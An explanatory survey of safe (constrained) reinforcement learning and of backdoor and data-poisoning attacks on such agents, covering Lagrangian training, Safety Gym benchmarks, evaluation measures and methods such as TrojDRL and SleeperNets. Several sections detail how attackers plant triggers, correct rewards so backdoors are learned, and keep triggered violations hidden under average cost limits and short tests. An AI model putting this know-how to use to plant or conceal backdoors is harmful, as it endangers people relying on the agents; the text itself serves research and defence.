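# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on safe reinforcement learning agents

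## Constrained reinforcement learning and attacks on its training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching a destination quickly will cut through a hazard whenever that is faster. Safe (or constrained) reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as time steps spent inside a hazard. The trainer sets a cost limit, and the agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within that limit.

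Constrained reinforcement learning depends on training that no one has tampered with. The agent learns what is costly from signals that third-party software computes, often in a simulator or from a dataset that third parties assembled, and the user may receive only the trained neural network. Someone who tampers with any of these can produce an agent that constantly exceeds its cost limit, or one that stays within the limit until a chosen trigger appears. Most research on such tampering concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no cost signal or limit. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier study, from 2024, that planted a backdoor in a safe agent.

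### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c \geq 0$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution of starting states. The agent follows a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. At every step $t$ it collects a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and two expected totals describe the policy as a whole:

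$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

A discount factor slightly below one makes later amounts count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. With $\kappa$ as the cost limit, the aim of training is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq \kappa.$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. If one drops $c$ and $\kappa$, ordinary reinforcement learning remains.

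The constraint applies to an average over episodes, so a feasible policy may exceed $\kappa$ in many episodes as long as others make up for it. Some stricter versions limit the probability of a bad episode or the mean of the worst episodes, but most of the literature uses the average. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assigned a cost of 1 to every unsafe time step, ran episodes of 1,000 steps without discounting, and set the limit at 25, so their agents were allowed to spend an average of one step in forty in an unsafe state.

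### Lagrangian training

An obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray and colleagues object that one cannot know in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) reports both failures in tests on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25%. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.1, the humanoid averaged 28.5%, still over the limit, while the "half-cheetah" fell to 13.9% and earned a reward of about zero.

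The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on each unit of cost. A typical implementation repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Fit the critics, which are learned estimates of future reward and future cost.
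3. Change the policy a little in the direction that increases $r - \lambda c$.
4. Compare the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ of the batch with the limit and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_c - \kappa)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while cost exceeds $\kappa$ and falls while cost is below it. The policy has to change faster than the multiplier, so that it adapts to each value before the multiplier moves again. Tessler and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to a feasible policy, but only under conditions that a real task may not meet. One condition is that gradient descent on cost alone never gets stuck at an infeasible point.

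Their own algorithm, RCPO (the initials of the paper's title), includes the penalty $\lambda c$ in the reward, so that a single critic can estimate the penalised total. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested, add the multiplier to PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that limit how much a policy can change in one update. The documentation of the software library OmniSafe, *On-Policy Algorithms*, groups all three as plain Lagrangian methods. They remain in practical use. For example, *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) presents RCPO as a representative way to hold long-run climate violations near a threshold.

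Without an attack on training, the method works reasonably well. Ray and colleagues compared each algorithm with unconstrained PPO across the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian's overshoot of the limit was only 2.6% of PPO's, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 1.8%. However, the two earned only about 24% and 33% of PPO's reward, respectively, and some of that shortfall came from robots that never learned to walk safely at all.

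Compliance during training is less reliable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the plain multiplier behaves like integral control. It accumulates past excess, so it reacts late and the cost swings back and forth across the limit. They added terms that respond to the present excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still targets this oscillation and treats both earlier updates as special cases of a more general controller.

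### An example with two routes

Suppose a robot must cross a yard by one of two routes. The short route passes through a hazard and brings a reward of 10 at a cost of 40. The detour brings a reward of 7 at a cost of 5. The cost limit is $\kappa = 25$, and all figures are totals per episode.

Always taking the short route is infeasible, and always taking the detour leaves 20 units of the cost limit unused. A better policy chooses randomly at the start of each episode, taking the short route with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise. Its expected cost is $40p + 5(1-p)$, which reaches the limit of 25 at $p = 4/7$. Its expected reward is then $10 \cdot \tfrac{4}{7} + 7 \cdot \tfrac{3}{7} = \tfrac{61}{7}$, or about 8.7. No feasible policy in this yard has a higher expected reward, but the robot still incurs a cost of 40 in four episodes out of seven on average.

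The matching multiplier is the price at which the robot has no reason to prefer either route:

$$10 - 40\lambda = 7 - 5\lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \tfrac{3}{35} \approx 0.086.$$

The short route is better when $\lambda$ is below this value, and the detour is better when it is above. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is $\alpha = 0.002$, and the learner switches at once to the better route. The short route exceeds the limit by 15, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.03 a round, to 0.03, 0.06 and then 0.09. At 0.09 the robot switches to the detour, which is 20 below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.05. From then on $\lambda$ repeats a seven-round cycle, with four rounds on the short route and three on the detour. The average over the cycle is exactly the best mixture, but no single round has a cost near the limit of 25. Real policies change gradually and swing less abruptly,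 but this is the oscillation that Stooke and colleagues set out to damp. Because of it, the policy a trainer saves depends on when training stops.

### Training from a fixed dataset

Offline safe reinforcement learning removes the first of the four steps. The learner receives a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with their rewards and costs, and never runs its own policy. If the method still uses a multiplier, the learner has to estimate $\hat{J}_c$ from the recordings, typically with a cost critic, and it cannot discover by experience that a route recorded as low-cost actually has a high cost.

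Some offline methods select trajectories instead of using a multiplier. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects them with a learned score and trains the policy to imitate them. A policy that imitated only the truly safe trajectories stayed within the cost budget on eight of nine tasks. Weighting individual steps was less reliable. Even with scores from an oracle, cost reached 235 and 169 on two simulated robots, against a budget of 20. *OSIL* (2026) instead infers what is unsafe from a small set of high-reward, high-cost trajectories labeled as non-preferred.

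In each case, the choice and labelling of the recordings largely determine how safe the policy is, so the dataset is an attractive target for attackers. Poisoned datasets have already been used to attack offline agents. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes a variant for ordinary offline reinforcement learning in which the hidden behaviour activates only when the owner later tries to remove the influence of some of the data.

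### Tempting policies

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best feasible policy. Tempting policies are the reason a constraint is needed. In the yard, every policy that takes the short route with a probability above 4/7 is tempting. If the limit were 40 or more, no policy would be tempting, and the robot could ignore the cost.

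Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because it earns more reward than the best feasible policy and so cannot itself be feasible. But not every policy that breaks the constraint is tempting. A robot that drove in circles inside the hazard would break the limit and earn nothing.

A second result is that if tempting policies exist and the agent may toss a coin once per episode, the best feasible policy has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. If the expected cost were lower, the agent could gain reward by mixing in a little of a tempting policy, just as the robot in the yard gains by moving from the detour to the 4/7 mixture. A perfectly trained safe agent therefore has no margin, and the smallest push towards more reward takes it over the limit.

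This is why an attack on a safe agent can raise reward and cost together. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an attacker generally wants to lower the reward, and an operator would look for a drop. But if tampering moves the safe robot from the 4/7 mixture to the short route, reward rises from 8.7 to 10 while cost rises from 25 to 40, so an operator who watches only the reward sees an improvement.

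The argument does not fully hold for imperfect agents. More reward guarantees a violation only when it exceeds the highest reward a safe policy can earn, and trained policies may well fall short of that level. For example, a robot that has learned to take only the detour can start taking each route half the time, which raises its reward from 7 to 8.5 without violating the constraint, since its cost is still only 22.5.

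Liu and colleagues took policies that PPO-Lagrangian had trained to nearly zero cost and slightly altered their observations at test time. At each step, their maximum-reward attack searches for the altered observation that will lead the policy to take the action with the highest estimated reward. On a task in which a simulated car earns reward for speed but must respect a speed limit, the attack raised reward from 561 to 625 and cost from 0.2 to 184. On a task in which the car follows a circle that extends beyond a safe region, cost rose from 1.3 to 89, but reward fell from 447 to 296. With a drone on the circle task, reward fell from 707 to 122 while cost rose from 4.6 to 20. So an attacker can achieve both high reward and high cost on some tasks but not on others, at least with perturbations of this size.

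One attack from ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the policy's actions as far as possible from what they would have been. It cut the reward effectively but often failed to raise the cost, and on the car's circle task it damaged safety less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that performs badly may never get near the hazard. Results on ordinary agents, where success means lost reward, are therefore weak evidence about whether the same attack would cause constraint violations.

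### Attacks before and after deployment

The attacks just described do not alter training. The attacker changes what a trained, fixed policy observes while it operates, for instance through a compromised sensor, and the agent is safe again once the interference stops. The attacks of Liu and colleagues require access to the victim's own networks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a deployed controller that needs only 20 recorded safe episodes and practice in a matching environment. The attacker uses these to infer the constraint (inverse constrained reinforcement learning), then perturbs the controller's observations.

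Defences against such perturbations generally assume that nobody has tampered with training. For example, *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a more robust policy without attacking the agent during data collection, but, as its title indicates, the method requires uncorrupted data.

Data poisoning takes place earlier. The attacker alters or adds training data or feedback, and the agent learns something its trainer did not intend, which affects every later episode. The effect depends heavily on which signal the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can edit the cost labels in the yard and records 20 for the short route instead of 40. The learner finds a route with reward 10 that appears to be within the limit. It takes that route every time, the multiplier stays at zero, and the training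 log shows a cost of 20. The attacker would need to hide only 15 of the 40 units to produce the same behavior.

Suppose instead that the attacker can edit only the reward, and raises it for the short route from 10 to 100. The best feasible mixture is still 4/7, because it depends only on the costs and the limit. But the multiplier must climb to $93/35$, or about 2.7, before the detour becomes competitive. With the step size used above, the robot spends 89 rounds over the limit before it first switches, compared with 3 in honest training. If training stops before then, the saved policy is unsafe. The general form of RCPO also allows the trainer to cap the multiplier, and a cap below $93/35$ leaves the policy unsafe too. With a cap of 1, for example, the short route is worth $100 - 40 = 60$ and the detour $7 - 5 = 2$. True cost labels thus give an ideal Lagrangian learner some protection against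 false rewards, but it has none against false costs. How much of that protection remains with imperfect critics and limited training has to be tested empirically.

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular sensor value or arrangement of objects. The attacker can plant it by poisoning the training data or by directly controlling the training procedure. In the yard, a backdoored robot would follow the 4/7 mixture in clean episodes and take the short route in every triggered one. Guo and colleagues consider backdoors harder to defend against than test-time perturbations because the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears. They also note that most earlier backdoors, all in ordinary reinforcement learning, aimed to reduce reward and did not involve safety constraints.

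Because the constraint applies to the average cost over all episodes, a backdoored agent can satisfy it while exceeding the limit in triggered episodes. Suppose a cautious robot uses the detour in clean episodes and the short route in triggered ones, and the trigger appears in one episode out of ten. Its overall expected cost is $0.9 \cdot 5 + 0.1 \cdot 40 = 8.5$, far below the limit of 25. The cost of 40 is visible only when the triggered episodes are averaged separately.

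Studies differ widely in what the attacker can control. The table lists the possibilities, with an example of each for the two routes.

| Under the attacker's control | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Distort a sensor after deployment so that the robot turns into the hazard, or insert a trigger into selected training steps |
| Action | Replace the robot's chosen turn with the turn into the short route during training |
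| Reward | Credit the short route with more than 10 |
| Cost label | Record 20 for the short route instead of 40 |
| Dataset | Add or edit recorded crossings so that the short route looks cheap, or so that it always follows the trigger |
| Simulator | Leave the hazard out of the training yard while the real yard still has it |
| Finished model | Train or retrain the network and hand it over with a backdoor inside |

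Guo and colleagues assume an attacker near the strong end of this range, a third party who trains the policy for the user or supplies a trained policy that the user downloads and perhaps fine-tunes. This supplier controls both the training signals and the network. Someone who contributes recordings to a public dataset controls only those recordings and may not know which algorithm will learn from them, so an attack that works for the supplier may be impossible for the contributor.

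## Test environments and measures of a broken constraint

The main studies of tampered training in safe agents all use Safety Gym, its successor, or recordings of the same kind of task. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019. Its small robots move around a flat arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) counted it among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. The software that connected it to MuJoCo lost support after 2021, so Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added more robots and tasks.

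### Robots, tasks and costs

Point is the simplest robot. It moves in a plane, with one actuator for driving forwards and backwards and another for turning. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it must coordinate the two drives to steer. Ant, which Safety-Gymnasium added, has four legs and eight motorised hinges, and must learn to walk before it can navigate.

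Each robot carries an accelerometer, a velocimeter, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, each of which returns three numbers. Point has only these 12 readings of its own body. Car has 24, because it also senses the orientation and rotation speed of its rear wheel, and Ant has 40, mostly from its joints. A simulated lidar adds readings about surrounding objects. An attacker can therefore build a trigger from a body sensor or from the arrangement of objects in the arena, and researchers have tried both.

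The attack studies use five tasks:

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Approaching and reaching a goal, which then jumps to a random place | Entering hazards, touching or moving vases |
| Push | Reaching a box and pushing it to a goal | Entering hazards |
| Button | Approaching and pressing the highlighted button | Entering hazards, pressing a wrong button, hitting moving obstacles |
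| Circle | Moving quickly around a circle | Crossing the walls that cut off part of the circle |
| Velocity | Moving fast | Exceeding a speed limit |

A hazard is a marked area that the robot can drive straight through, at a cost. A vase is a fragile object that gets in the robot's way. In the Circle task, a robot at position $(x, y)$ with velocity $v$ receives

$$r = \frac{v \cdot (-y,\, x)}{1 + \big|\,\|(x,y)\| - d\,\big|}, \qquad c = \mathbb{1}\big[\,|x| > x_{\text{lim}}\big].$$

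The numerator is large when the robot circles the centre quickly, and the denominator reduces the reward as the robot moves away from the circle of radius $d$. The cost is 1 at every step beyond the walls at $\pm x_{\text{lim}}$ and 0 otherwise. Since the circle extends past the walls, the path with the highest reward breaks the constraint.

By default, Safety Gym reports a cost of 0 or 1 per step, however many objects the robot hits and however hard. Ji and colleagues argue that this discards information, because knocking a vase away at speed should incur a higher cost than brushing against it. Costs from the two suites are therefore not always on the same scale.

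Both suites usually set the cost limit at 25, but how far an unconstrained agent exceeds it varies greatly between tasks. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, ordinary PPO averaged a cost of 48 on the easier Point version of Goal and 944 on Ant's Velocity task. An attack that made a safe agent ignore its constraint would therefore raise its cost to about twice the limit on the first task and almost 38 times the limit on the second. A small increase in cost on a Goal task may still be most of the increase possible there.

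Unattacked agents often exceed the limit too. In the same tests, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost above 25 on 15 of the 40 navigation tasks. A cost above $\kappa$ is evidence of an attack only if an honestly trained agent stays below $\kappa$ on the same task.

### Recorded datasets

Offline studies often use recordings from DSRL, also known as OSRL, a collection that Liu, Guo and colleagues published in 2023 with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

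The cost limit is a separate choice. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) set the limit $\kappa$ at 10 when testing a defence on poisoned versions of these datasets, while *Certified Safety Curation* used 20. A policy with an average cost of 15 would exceed the first limit but meet the second. A defence can also reduce the cost without bringing it within the limit. In one test on the Point robot's Goal task, the *Safe-RULE* defence reduced the cost from 31.1 to 17.5, which the results table marks as an improvement although it is still above the limit.

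### What each attack study tested

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024) were the first to plant a backdoor in a safe agent, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their agents learn from a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements over time, such as "reach the goal eventually and always avoid the hazard". The rule has no cost limit, and a single contact with an unsafe region breaks it.

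| Study | Robots and tasks | Requirement | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Liu and Kong | Point on Goal, Circle, Push and Button | Never enter an unsafe region | Violation rate, time to failure |
| Guo and colleagues | Point, Car and Ant on Goal | Mean cost of at most 25 | Mean cost and reward, two yes-or-no tests |
| Jiang, Zhu and Kong | Recordings of Point on Goal and Push, Car on Circle, Ant on Velocity | Mean cost of at most 10 | Mean cost and reward |

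All three studies include the Point robot on a Goal task, but their arenas differ. Jiang, Liu and Kong used three hazards, while Guo and colleagues used eight hazards and five vases. The results therefore cannot be ranked against one another, even where the task has the same name.

### Mean cost and rare triggers

The most common measure is the mean episode cost. For $N$ test episodes, where $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $i$, it is

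$$\hat{J}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} c_{i,t},$$

and the policy passes if $\hat{J}_c \leq \kappa$. This matches the constraint that the agent trained on, but the result depends on which episodes go into the average.

The cautious backdoored robot in the yard takes the detour (cost 5) in clean episodes and the short route (cost 40) in triggered ones. If a share $f$ of all episodes contains the trigger, the mean cost is

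$$5(1-f) + 40f = 5 + 35f.$$

At $f = 10\%$ this gives the 8.5 calculated earlier. The mean does not reach the limit of 25 until $f = 4/7$, so the backdoor could fire in more than half of all episodes and the policy would still pass. In general, if clean episodes cost $C_0$ on average and triggered ones $C_1$, with $C_0 < \kappa < C_1$, the overall mean stays within the limit as long as

$$f \leq \frac{\kappa - C_0}{C_1 - C_0}.$$

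An attacker can therefore leave more room under the cost limit for triggered episodes by making the agent more cautious than necessary in clean ones. If the robot followed the best feasible mixture when clean, at a cost of exactly 25, any trigger would push the true mean over the limit. But at $f = 10\%$ the mean would rise only to 26.5. Over 100 episodes, chance moves the average of this mixture by about 1.7, so a tester would struggle to notice the increase.

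The attack studies can compute separate averages for triggered episodes because the researchers know the trigger. A buyer who does not know the trigger may never see it. If it appears in one episode in a hundred, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no triggered episodes. Checking the highest-cost episodes helps only partly, because a clean agent that mixes the two routes also produces many episodes with a cost of 40.

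### Violation rate and time to failure

Jiang, Liu and Kong use a violation rate instead of costs, defined as the share of 1,000 test episodes in which the agent breaks the safety rule at least once. With that many episodes, the sampling error of the rate for a given policy is at most about 1.6 percentage points. A few extreme episodes cannot dominate the result because each episode counts at most once.

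But the violation rate counts a brief contact the same as a long stay in the hazard. A policy can also satisfy a cost limit and still have a high violation rate. In the yard, even the detour has a cost of 5, so under an "always avoid" rule every route is a violation and the most cautious robot has a rate of 100%. If a violation instead means an episode with a cost above 25, the best feasible policy has a rate of 57%. A high violation rate in an agent trained under a strict avoidance rule therefore does not establish whether a Lagrangian agent would exceed its average limit, and vice versa.

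The violation rate also needs a baseline. For a trigger that the attacker inserts into the sensor data, the baseline is the same policy's rate without the trigger. In one version of the attack on the Goal task, the rate was 60% with the trigger and 13% without it, so most of the violations depended on the trigger.

In another version, the trigger is the robot coming within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe region. A robot can hardly enter a region without first coming near it, so practically every violation counts as triggered, and there is no clean baseline of this kind. An untampered policy's violation rate would be the useful comparison, but Jiang, Liu and Kong report violation rates only for attacked policies. It is therefore unclear how many of these violations would have happened without the attack.

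The other measure, time to failure, is the average number of steps before the agent breaks the rule, which matters if an operator could intervene. Episodes without a violation have no failure time, so an attack that rarely works can still score well. On the Goal task, with 2% of training steps poisoned, an attack adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning caused violations in 36% of episodes, after 52 steps on average. The paper's own strongest sensor-triggered attack caused them in 60% of episodes but took 79 steps on average, so the two measures rank the attacks differently.

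Failure times also depend on the task. Violations in the Circle task came after more than 300 steps under every attack, while most violations in the Goal task came within 200. The robot may have further to travel in Circle before it meets a wall.

### Tests of effectiveness and stealthiness

Guo and colleagues reduce the outcome of a backdoor attack to two yes-or-no tests. Write $V_c$ for a policy's expected cumulative cost and $V_r$ for its expected cumulative reward, with a label for triggered or clean episodes. The backdoor is effective if

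$$V_c^{\text{trig}} > V_c^{\text{clean}} \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\text{trig}} > \kappa,$$

and stealthy if

$$V_r^{\text{trig}} \geq V_r^{\text{clean}} \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\text{clean}} \leq \kappa.$$

A successful attack makes the agent exceed the cost limit when the trigger is present and stay within it otherwise, without losing reward when triggered. The backdoored robot in the yard easily meets these criteria, with a cost of 40 and a reward of 10 when triggered, compared with a cost of 5 and a reward of 7 otherwise.

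The definitions are stated in expected values, but the experiments use averages over 100 episodes and allow no margin for chance. One backdoored policy for the Point robot had a mean cost of 24.99 in clean episodes and 25.78 in triggered ones, with spreads of 28.21 and 31.26, both larger than the means. The policy passes both tests, but it passes the clean one by only 0.01.

Cost cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that many episodes have low costs and some have very high ones. For example, if 40 of 100 triggered episodes each have a cost of 64 and the other 60 have a cost of zero, the mean is 25.6 and the standard deviation is about 31, close to the reported figures, and the backdoor counts as effective. With 39 high-cost episodes instead of 40, the mean drops to 24.96 and the backdoor counts as a failure.

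The typical error of such an average is its standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For the triggered mean it is about 3.1, four times the 0.78 by which that mean exceeds the limit. The difference between triggered and clean episodes is 0.79, with a standard error of 4.2. If the true difference were 0.79, a tester would need about 11,000 episodes of each kind for it to equal two standard errors. Guo and colleagues call the spreads variances, not standard deviations, but even if they are variances, the difference is only about one standard error. Other policies in the same experiments separate the two conditions far more clearly, so the weakness lies in treating every pass as equal.

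A more basic problem is that neither test compares the agent with an untampered one. The trigger in these experiments is a fixed arrangement of the five vases, so it changes the task as well as activating the backdoor. The researchers also ran nine safe policies without backdoors, with the vases placed randomly and in the trigger arrangement, and two of these policies meet the definition of effectiveness. On the Point robot's Goal task, the cost of a TRPO-Lagrangian policy rose from 28.2 with random placement to 31.4 with the trigger arrangement, and the cost of an RCPO policy rose from 26.2 to 26.3. Both fail the stealthiness test because their cost without the trigger is already over 25, and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy also earned slightly less reward with the trigger arrangement.

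The measure of stealthiness has the same gap. A backdoored policy that earned half the reward of an honest one in clean episodes could still pass, though a user who could compare the two would notice at once. A stronger test would run both policies in both arrangements and measure whether the trigger raises the backdoored policy's cost more than the honest policy's.

### When zero cost means failure

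An agent can also have a low cost without having learned to do its task safely. A robot that never leaves its starting place will usually avoid every hazard, and one that barely moves cannot exceed a speed limit. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of exactly zero on the harder Ant version of Goal, but its reward was 1.01, compared with 86.14 for unconstrained PPO. Its mean cost was 0.02 or less on eight of the 40 navigation tasks, and its reward on each of those eight was at most about 13% of PPO's.

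Poisoning can make an agent incompetent without raising its cost, so measuring an attack's effect requires reward as well as cost. In *Safe-RULE*, one offline algorithm trained on poisoned Ant recordings had a cost of zero and a reward of about −3,000, on a task where several other policies earned more than 2,500. The agent had become useless, but judging by cost alone would count it as perfectly safe and the attack as a failure. A defence that restored the agent's ability to run might well raise its cost.

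On the Velocity task for a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian also had zero cost but earned 43% of the unconstrained reward, so zero cost is not always a sign of failure. Only the reward distinguishes this case from a failure, so cost figures need the matching reward beside them.

### From simulated arenas to physical systems

Simulation suits some questions well because researchers know the true constraint cost of every step, can train clean and tampered agents under identical conditions, and can run a thousand triggered episodes without hurting anyone. If a backdoored policy reliably enters hazards in simulation, the experiment shows that the attacker's access was enough to make the learning algorithm produce that behaviour.

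Results in simulation are only weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a real robot. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their suite may transfer poorly to complex safety-critical applications, and that the suite leaves out many constraints that matter when people work alongside machines. The policies in these studies are also trained and tested under the same simulated physics. On real hardware, a policy without a backdoor might break its limit because the floor is slippery, and such differences from the simulation might also strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

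The triggers are also unusually exact. Jiang, Liu and Kong set an acceleration reading to 5, and Guo and colleagues put one vase at the centre of the arena and four others exactly one unit away from it. Real sensors are noisy and people do not place objects to the millimetre, so a physical trigger would have to tolerate some error. But a trigger that tolerates too much might fire by accident during testing and expose the attack.

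The biggest difference between test environments is what cost means. A simulated robot can spend 40 steps in a hazard and still carry on towards its goal, so it makes sense to give it a budget of 25 unsafe steps. For a vehicle that could hit a pedestrian, even one collision is too many, so the violation rate is the more relevant measure, although a simulated collision doesn't show how much harm a real one would do.

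## How backdoors are planted in reinforcement learning agents

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to insert a trigger into a few training observations and change the reward at those steps so that a chosen target action earns the highest reward. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, call the result an action-level backdoor. In a policy-level backdoor, the trigger switches the agent to an entirely different course of behaviour. Researchers developed action-level attacks on ordinary agents, which are trained only to maximise reward.

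### A trigger and a fixed bonus

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first such attack. Their agents learned to play six Atari games from screen images. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner of the latest frame. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to the image and set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 otherwise. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents play badly when the patch was present, though they still played normally without it.

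The negative reward matters because an actor-critic algorithm strengthens an action according to its advantage, the difference between the reward expected after that action and the critic's estimate for the state. If every triggered step brought +1, the critic's estimate for the triggered state would rise, and no action there would have a higher advantage than the others.

A strong attacker, such as a company that trains the agent for a client, can also override the agent's actions. In *TrojDRL*, this attacker forces the target action at half of the triggered steps and some other action at the rest, so the learner sees examples of both. A weak attacker controls only observations and rewards, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action. An agent that chooses among a few game buttons will soon try it, but one that sets several motor torques may almost never come close to the target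 by chance.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

A learner also counts the reward that comes later. Let $b$ be the bonus for the target action and $-b$ the reward for any other. If the target action leads to state $s'_+$ and another action leads to $s'_a$, the learner prefers the target only if

$$b + \gamma V(s'_+) > -b + \gamma V(s'_a), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2b > \gamma\big(V(s'_a) - V(s'_+)\big),$$

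where $V$ is expected future reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for as long as it keeps driving, the discount factor is 0.99, and the target action ends the episode in a crash. Driving on is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the right-hand side is 99 and the bonus must exceed 49.5. A bonus of 1 has no chance.

A very large bonus for the target action can spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour. If triggers appear at random during training, a longer route offers more opportunities to collect the bonus, so the agent may learn to take it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that for any fixed bonus and any poisoning rate $\beta$, there is a task on which the target action is not optimal, and another on which the agent learns a worse policy for clean episodes. In their example of the second task, the agent prefers a slow path to a fast one whenever the discount factor $\gamma$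 is greater than $1 - \beta$. With triggers at 1% of steps, this happens at any discount factor above 0.99.

### Correcting the reward with value estimates

The *SleeperNets* attack removes future reward from the comparison. Write $\tilde{s}$ for the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $a^+$ for the target action. The attacker makes two changes:

- At a triggered step, the reward becomes $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.
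- At the step before, which leads from a clean state into $\tilde{s}$, the reward becomes $r - \gamma V(\tilde{s}) + \gamma V(s)$.

When the learner adds the discounted value of the next state to the first of these rewards, the two future terms cancel:

$$V(\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\big] = \pi(a^+ \mid \tilde{s}).$$

The value of a triggered state therefore equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. In the crash example, crashing is worth 1 and driving on is worth $-99 + 99 = 0$. The change at the preceding step stops the trigger from making the states before it look better or worse than they are.

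Two theorems describe the optimal policies of the poisoned task. A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in the clean states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally and that each corresponds to exactly one clean observation. The attacker must also know the true value of the current policy in every state. The theorems apply to optimal policies, which a neural network only approximates.

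In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends and estimates each value from the discounted rewards that followed. Rathbun and colleagues call this an outer-loop attack because the attacker edits whole trajectories before the learner uses them. *TrojDRL* is an inner-loop attack, in which the attacker must decide at each step without seeing what comes next. Both attacks require some access to the training system.

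*SleeperNets* reports 100% attack success in six environments, including Atari games, simulated driving and Bitcoin trading. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed at least 96.5% as well as an unpoisoned agent. On a motorway merging task, the weak version of TrojDRL reached 57.2% attack success. The clearest evidence for the correction comes from a car racing game, where attack success with the larger of two bonuses was 22.3% without the future-reward term, 73.7% with half of it and 100% with all of it.

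The correction can produce conspicuous rewards, such as the −99 in the crash example. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that earlier attacks rely on rewards far outside the environment's natural range and fail once the trainer enforces that range. Its own attack, which manipulates actions as well as rewards, still achieved 100% success on multiple environments under this restriction. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes SpecDRL, which addresses other weaknesses of outer-loop attacks. Its triggers alter the observation in its least sensitive directions, and the attacker poisons the time steps with the most influence on learning, judged by the reward still to come and the critic's prediction error.

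### A Safety-Gymnasium robot without a cost limit

One of the six environments in *SleeperNets* is the Car robot's Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium. The agent is trained with ordinary PPO, on reward alone. The trigger sets four of the 16 lidar readings for vases to their maximum, as if a vase stood directly in front of, behind, to the left and to the right of the car. The task contains only one vase, so this combination of readings cannot occur naturally. The target action is to accelerate.

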